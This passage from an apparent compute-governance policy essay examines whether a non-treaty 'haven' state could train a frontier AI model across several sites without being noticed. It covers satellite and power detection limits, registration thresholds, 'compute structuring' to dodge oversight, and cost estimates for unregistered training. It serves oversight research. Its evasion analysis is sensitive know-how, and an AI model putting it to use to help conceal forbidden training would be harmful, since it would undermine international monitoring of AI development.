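China's national programme for pooling computing, "East Data, West Computing", sends work from the crowded east coast to western regions with plenty of wind, solar and hydroelectric power. Xinhua reports more than 70 high-capacity routes between computing hubs and other regions, and 2,185 exaflops of AI computing nationwide by June 2026. If those are 16-bit operations, that equals about 2.2 million H100s, 22 times the haven's stock. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes a draft plan to join the country's scattered facilities into one network by 2028, with at least 80% of the core technology from Chinese suppliers.

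China's integrated computing network is mostly a scheduling programme. It sends each job to a place with spare chips and cheap power (People's Daily Online, *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities*, 2026), and a job that runs entirely in Inner Mongolia doesn't need to be split across sites. But the programme also builds the fibre and control software that a split run would use.

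Claims about training one model across the whole country are weaker. The China Environment for Network Innovation, a research network, links 40 cities with 55,000 kilometres of optical lines. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) reports that its director, Liu Yunjie, told a state newspaper the network achieves 98% of a single centre's efficiency. In China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), he says that training a model with around 100 billion weights takes over 500,000 rounds, each lasting about 16 seconds on the network.

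In its demonstration, the network transferred 72 terabytes in 1.6 hours, or 100 gigabits a second. At that speed, sending a 16-bit gradient for 100 billion weights takes exactly 16 seconds. Liu's figure may therefore be only the time for the exchange, in which case it would not measure how well the chips were used. China Telecom's trial is better evidence because the number of chips and the link are both stated.

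### Limits on a campus and limits on a country

A cap on power at one campus fails against any operator that can find several smaller power connections and link the sites. The operator loses a few per cent of its speed with good fibre, and perhaps a third of its computing without it. At the haven's size, the cap may not force the operator to split its chips between sites. The aluminium smelter in Bahrain that Epoch AI uses for comparison draws 1.6 gigawatts, 11 times what the haven needs. A government that already has such a smelter could shut part of it and run all its chips on the same power connection.

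Rules that add up the power of neighbouring sites don't help much. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) describes a new rule in parts of the eastern United States that combines related facilities within one mile of each other once they reach 50 megawatts. Sites 300 kilometres apart would count separately. An agreement to limit power would have to count all the power one operator uses, wherever it is, as the American export rule already does for chips in linked data centres.

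Limits on equipment last longer, but splitting changes which equipment matters. Five sites of 28 megawatts need the same total transformer and generator capacity as one of 140, but in smaller units that more companies make and more customers buy. A ban on only the largest turbines would not cover these units. AI companies already use such substitutes. *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026) describes data centre tents that take three months to build and get their power from jet engines. Lorica writes that Anthropic is reportedly paying $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators. At that price, enough generators for the haven would cost $280 million, about 15% of the price of its racks.

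An equipment ban would stop the haven only if it covered generators and transformers of the size that towns and factories use, and took effect before the haven had bought them. Chips are the only thing that every site needs and few other buyers want, which is one reason Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant when training is split across sites.

Splitting a training run across sites does not get around a limit on the country's total power supply, because five sites use at least as much power in total as one site would for the same run. Whether the limit stops a run depends on how much power the run needs compared with what the grid can supply.

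Suppose the haven is a small state with one grid and a peak demand of 1 gigawatt. Its 140-megawatt run would take 14% of that. All five sites would draw on the same power stations, so splitting the run would relieve only local lines and substations. Even that relief isn't certain. Lorica cites one simulation in which two sites totalling 11 megawatts overloaded a transformer in San Francisco, and another in which a 25-megawatt site near Houston had spare power at night but almost none on summer afternoons. If such a state imports its fuel or its generators, outsiders can limit its total power supply. The government could still take 140 megawatts from other users, which would be painful but not impossible. A run ten times the size would need 1.4 gigawatts, more than the whole grid's peak demand, however the operator divided it.

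In a large state with several regional grids and a peak demand of 100 gigawatts, the same run would use 0.14% of that peak. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year. A large haven could make the same arrangement, and low-communication training would suit it because one site can slow down for a few hours without stopping the others. Such a state may also make its own transformers and turbines. If it does, outsiders could hardly restrict its power until its runs reached many gigawatts, and any haven that could fill sites of that size would already have millions of chips.

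## Whether a split training run in a haven would be noticed

Withholding equipment or power works best if outsiders learn of a run before the chips are in place. They have to find the haven's sites and then show that they are training a forbidden model. The haven has no duty to declare anything, so most of the evidence must come from other sources.

### What each kind of site looks like from outside

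*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that work without the suspect state's consent: satellite and aerial images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. What these methods reveal depends on how the haven has arranged its chips.

| Sign | A few large campuses on dedicated fibre | Several medium sites on leased lines | Many small sites on internet connections |
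|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and heat | Obvious on satellite images | Usually recognisable above about 10 MW | Nothing distinctive |
| Grid load | New substations and power lines | Like a factory or a cryptocurrency mine | Like any small business |
| New fibre | Often trenches and optical equipment | None needed | None needed |
| Chip purchases | Large | Somewhat larger for the same model | Several times larger for the same model |
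| Staff | Big teams in a few places | Smaller teams in several places | Installers and technicians in hundreds of places |

Large data-centre campuses are very hard to miss. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that even public satellite images show the power lines of aluminium smelters and other plants that use as much electricity as these campuses. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans. They think data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

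Cooling equipment explains most of this pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but needs only about 2,000 square metres of building. Removing that much heat usually takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chillers that hospitals and hotels have, and at 100, ordinary air-conditioning units are enough.

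The evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts is thin and comes mainly from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. In his sample, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a single open study can't establish the smallest site an intelligence agency could find. They treat satellites as a first filter before other checks.

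Electricity records, for anyone who can get them, also make large sites easier to find than small ones. AI sites draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check individually. But millions of businesses use about as much electricity as a site with 100 H100-equivalents. Even a large, steady load may come from something other than AI, such as a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the country, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts.

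Small sites are therefore the hardest to see, but they waste the most computing. If the haven spread its 100,000 H100-equivalents over a thousand sites, it would lose about three-quarters of its computing, according to Epoch AI's rule of thumb. Each site would also have only 100 H100s, too few to hold the haven's trillion-weight model.

### The haven's five sites

Each of the haven's five sites draws 28 megawatts and has 20,000 H100-equivalents, so all five are well above the size that satellites seem to detect reliably. If the haven builds them openly, other states will almost certainly know about them.

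If the haven tries to hide its sites, it is less clear whether they would be noticed. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but not impossible, and they don't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 either. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, a quarter the size of the haven's sites. None of them has tested this against a real attempt at concealment, and the most relevant evidence, the record of what intelligence agencies have found or missed, is secret.

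Splitting a run across five sites makes outsiders more likely to find at least one site but less likely to find them all. If each site independently had a 50% chance of being noticed, observers would find at least one 97% of the time and all five only 3% of the time. The real chances wouldn't be independent, because the same government would be hiding all five sites, and an observer who had found one would know better what to look for.

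A split training run would also be easier to notice in a smaller country. Where peak demand is 1 gigawatt, an unexplained load of 140 megawatts would be hard to hide in fuel import and power statistics. Economists have similarly compared electricity use with reported growth to question China's economic figures. Where peak demand is 100 gigawatts, the same load would be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations.

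Sites also become harder to detect by size over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a year later the haven could train an equally capable model with 33,000 H100-equivalents. If it split them across five sites, each would draw about 9 megawatts, just below the limit in Clymer's test. After three years, each would draw about 1 megawatt. The draft treaty would restrict research on better training methods partly for this reason, but a haven outside the treaty could continue that research.

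### From a known site to a forbidden run

Once observers have found a site, they can estimate the most computation it could have done. Wasil and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the site's electricity use, but caution that such estimates may be good enough only to catch large violations. For one of the haven's sites, the estimate would be about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

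The limit on training runs determines how much more observers have to prove. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which cap training runs. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest cap, 10^24 FLOP, while one of the others is 10^25 and two are 10^27. A single haven site could use 70 times the lowest cap in 100 days, so observers wouldn't need to show that the five sites were working together. Under a cap of 10^26, each site could stay within the limit on its own, but the five together would pass it in about a month, so observers would have to prove that the sites were connected and sharing one run. Under a cap of 10^27, the haven's run would be legal.

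Capacity alone doesn't prove that a training run is under way. The site might be answering users' questions with an existing model, or have no AI chips. According to a 2024 estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use. AI's share has probably grown since then, but a large data centre still has many possible uses.

Fibre between two sites doesn't prove that they are sharing a training run either. Any business can buy the service that Lagonsin describes for linking two data centres, and companies also use such links to keep backups or move work to wherever chips are free. Researchers consider monitoring internet traffic a weak way to detect split runs.

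The evidence that could settle the matter is mostly inside the sites or in the heads of the people who work there. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check large-scale computing, each meant to work independently of the others:

- security features built into the chips, which could record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
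- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, to check that declared work accounts for all of a site's computing
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The first three methods require access to the chips, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade these methods until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews need the host's consent. Intelligence work is the only one of the six methods that they list as possibly feasible for a state acting alone.

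Baker and colleagues note that verifiers could presume a violation when a party to an agreement won't cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, so a refusal to admit inspectors can count as evidence. A haven that never joined the agreement has no obligation under it to admit them. Other states would have to decide how much suspicion justifies sanctions or an embargo, and they might act on much weaker evidence than a court would require.

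### Which chips count as one cluster

Legal definitions affect what outsiders see, because registration reveals sites that nobody would otherwise have looked for. The 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and had a separate threshold for clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations a second with links above 300 gigabits a second, combining the order with a later proposal for implementing it.

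The haven's entire stock performs about 10^20 operations a second. If an American company had divided the same chips equally among five data centres, each would have had a fifth of the reporting threshold, and the company wouldn't have had to report any of the centres. It would still have had to report the training run, at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but officials would have been less likely to notice if it didn't.

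The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a far lower threshold. Owners must register any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft treats chips as one set if they meet any of three conditions:

- they are in the same place
- the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second
- they are "networked to perform workloads together"

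The number 16 follows from the draft's limits on training. With efficient 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval and monitoring, and about two years to reach 10^24, the level at which it bans training. A small laboratory could therefore own an unregistered group of chips but could not do much harm with it, as long as the group was not combined with others.

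The speed limit was meant to keep such groups apart. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that 25 gigabits a second is faster than almost any connection outside a data centre but slower than the links developers normally use for training. That speed no longer separates training from other uses. Core Automation has joined two training sites with a 25-gigabit link, which wouldn't exceed the draft's limit, and the haven's sites need an average of only 7 gigabits a second.

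The draft doesn't depend on the speed limit alone, though. It counts chips that work together as one cluster however slow their connection, so the original wording already prohibited a split run across unregistered groups. The weakness is enforcement, because, as MIRI points out, an owner whose small group was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger.

These details make no difference for sites like the haven's. Each of the five has 1,250 times the threshold capacity in one place, so a party to the treaty would have to register them all even if they were not connected. The definition of a network matters only for groups too small to require registration on their own.

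### Splitting a run to stay below a threshold

Kryś and colleagues call dividing a training run into smaller jobs to avoid oversight "compute structuring". The name recalls the banking offence of breaking a large payment into amounts too small for the bank to report. In their example, a developer rents chips from several cloud companies at once, so no single company sees a job big enough to report. Low-communication methods make this much more practical. The companies would have to share customer information to detect it, and Kryś and colleagues consider progress on customer checks and workload monitoring too slow. They don't claim to know how likely anyone is to try it.

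Structuring is one of their four concerns about distributed and decentralised training. Another is proliferation, since more groups could build capable models, especially by training existing ones further. They also expect training to become harder to detect as it moves out of large data centres. The fourth concern is that training could become harder to shut down. If volunteers ran a network with no central coordinator, there would be no one a government could order to stop.

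These concerns don't apply equally to a haven. Its government doesn't need to hide from its own regulations, so structuring matters mainly if it rents chips in countries that belong to the agreement. Everyone knows who is in charge of the run, unlike one spread across volunteers, but outsiders can't order that government to shut it down. The concern about harder detection applies most directly, though less to 28-megawatt sites than to small ones.

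### What unregistered training might cost

Rahman, who also works at MIRI, has tried to estimate the cost of a training run that uses only sites below the draft treaty's registration threshold. He built a simulator based on published experiments and searched for the cheapest hardware that could exceed each of three regulatory limits in about two years over ordinary internet connections.

| Limit passed | Where it applies | Hardware cost | Single-site run of similar quality |
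|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the draft treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | Safety duties in the EU's AI Act | $31 million | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | Transparency duties in California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first tenfold increase in computing raises the cost about 20-fold, and the second raises it more than 120-fold. Efficiency falls as copies are added, and small sites have to overtrain small models. The last column accounts for both effects. The $3.8 billion network would nominally pass 10^26 FLOP, but a well-planned run at one site could produce an equally good model with a fifth of the computing.

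The cheapest case is the most worrying for the draft treaty because many companies, universities and wealthy individuals could afford its $1.6 million cost, about half the price of one Blackwell rack. But a model trained at that scale would be far behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP as a cautious limit, below the level at which they expect danger from 2025 methods.

The figures are less reliable for larger runs. Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, but his conclusions extend them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. The closest real run is Covenant-72B, which used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman updated the simulator after that run because its team had compressed messages much more than he had assumed possible. He considers the finding that split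 runs can get past the existing limits robust, but says the exact values are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for 10^24 FLOP is close to what people have already done, the one for 10^25 is a substantial extrapolation, and the one for 10^26 is best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

Some of the assumptions also favour the developer. Rahman assumes an unlimited supply of good text and sites that all finish each round on time. The two-year schedule makes sense only if the treaty has slowed progress everywhere. If chips, methods and budgets keep improving as fast as they do now, any run longer than about four and a half months will be overtaken by one that starts later with better equipment. To finish in six months instead, the developer would need at least four times as much hardware, and more people would have to know about it at the same time.

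A state host would have little reason to train on tiny sites unless it valued secrecy enough to accept a much smaller, slower and more expensive run. With $1.8 billion of Blackwell racks on five large sites, the haven can match a single-site run of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is about 12 times what Rahman's largest network, which costs twice as much, achieves in two years.

### A limit on memory

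Rahman proposes counting memory as well as speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their computing power, so a group of them could stay below 16 H100-equivalents while holding a much larger model than 16 H100s can. He recommends that owners also register any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI has since added this to the draft treaty.

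With the memory limit, the largest model that an unregistered group could train alone falls from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. The developer would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. In an April 2026 post summarizing the research before publication, MIRI wrote that the limit "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models. Rahman's May paper puts the increase at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The paper's figure is the better one to use because it is more specific and more recent.

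A government or a large company could afford either increase. The memory limit's main benefit is that it forces a run to use more sites, each of which needs a building, a power supply and people to look after it. The limit would have no legal force in the haven itself, but it would make it harder for the haven to use small unregistered groups in member states.

### Money, chips and people

Even a developer that spreads its chips widely has to buy them, get them delivered and hire people to run them. This is the main reply to fears about hidden training. MIRI argues that chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections together make such a network highly unlikely to stay secret. Rahman rates the main countermeasures separately for private developers and states.

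| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against a state | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

The ratings are his judgement rather than measurements. None is "high" against a state. Some of the "medium" ratings are too generous for a haven outside the agreement, because they are based on a state that has accepted the rules and is trying to cheat.

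Rahman estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, would take about $441 million in hardware. In a market economy, auditors and banks would easily notice a private company spending that much. A government can pay from a budget that no outsider audits, but if it buys from foreign companies, the payments also pass through the sellers' accounts and usually through foreign banks. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware and comparing the payments with customs data. This could work without the haven's consent, as long as the sellers or the banks are in member states.

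Chip purchases are probably the best sign of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than buildings because training can now combine many sites that are hard to find. Fewer than 20 factories make the necessary chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and only three companies make the fast memory these chips use. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory.

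The draft treaty sets up a chip registry. Within 120 days, each party lists the location, type, number and connections of all chips in its registered clusters, with serial numbers where possible. It updates the list at least every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A haven wouldn't submit a list, but the sellers' records would still show which chips had gone there. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace at some point.

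The haven could escape notice by using chips that people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced about three-quarters of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but about a million might remain untraced. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China alone. The haven's stock of about 44,000 Blackwells could easily be among the untraced chips. Import records also won't show chips that a state makes itself.

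A working registry would gradually close this gap. If no new chips could leave the system, investigators would need to find the old stock only once, and those chips would wear out and fall behind newer ones. A haven still buying chips when the agreement began would be much easier to detect than one that had finished buying years before.

**Location checks.** Engineers could also build chips whose location can be checked remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away by cable. Several servers in different places can narrow the chip's location to a region.

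The location check needs chips that can keep their keys safe from a government with physical access to them. Rahman says current chips lack the mechanism, and that engineers can't add it later unless suitable software is already in place. Chips that a haven bought before the agreement would therefore remain outside the system. Newer chips could stop replying, but thousands going silent together would alert the authorities. A location check also can't show what a chip is doing. If a haven openly keeps its chips at five known sites, the check would only confirm that they are there. It would be most useful for catching chips on their way to a haven from a country where the owner had promised to keep them.

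Whistleblower programmes look like a strong way to detect a private developer's split training run. A network with hundreds or thousands of sites needs buyers, installers and maintenance staff, and any of them could report it. US securities law offers a model, giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. In one case, three people who revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money shared $83 million. By May 2026 the US Senate had passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips.

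Whistleblowing is much harder to rely on in a haven. Baker and colleagues note that it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Five large sites need far fewer people than thousands of small ones, and a government can choose staff it trusts, watch them and punish their families. Foreign rewards are little use to someone who can't leave the country. Many employees may also see nothing wrong with the project, since it is legal where they live. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person to get around intimidation, but the haven's government would have to allow them.

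Foreigners are more likely to talk. Suppliers' engineers may have to install or repair the equipment, and some researchers may have trained or worked abroad. Scher and colleagues believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough that intelligence agencies might notice if a group of them moved to the haven or stopped publishing.

Inspections could provide proof that satellites can't, because inspectors can see at once whether a building contains AI chips. Rahman thinks finding a single site could expose the rest of the network. He recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time rather than one by one, because training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing a site.

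Inspections have good precedents among states that have agreed to them. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can inspect at short notice when one member suspects another of cheating. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would have to approve such inspections jointly. But none of these arrangements gives anyone the right to enter a state that hasn't signed. The haven would have to agree to let inspectors in, perhaps in exchange for chips or the lifting of sanctions.
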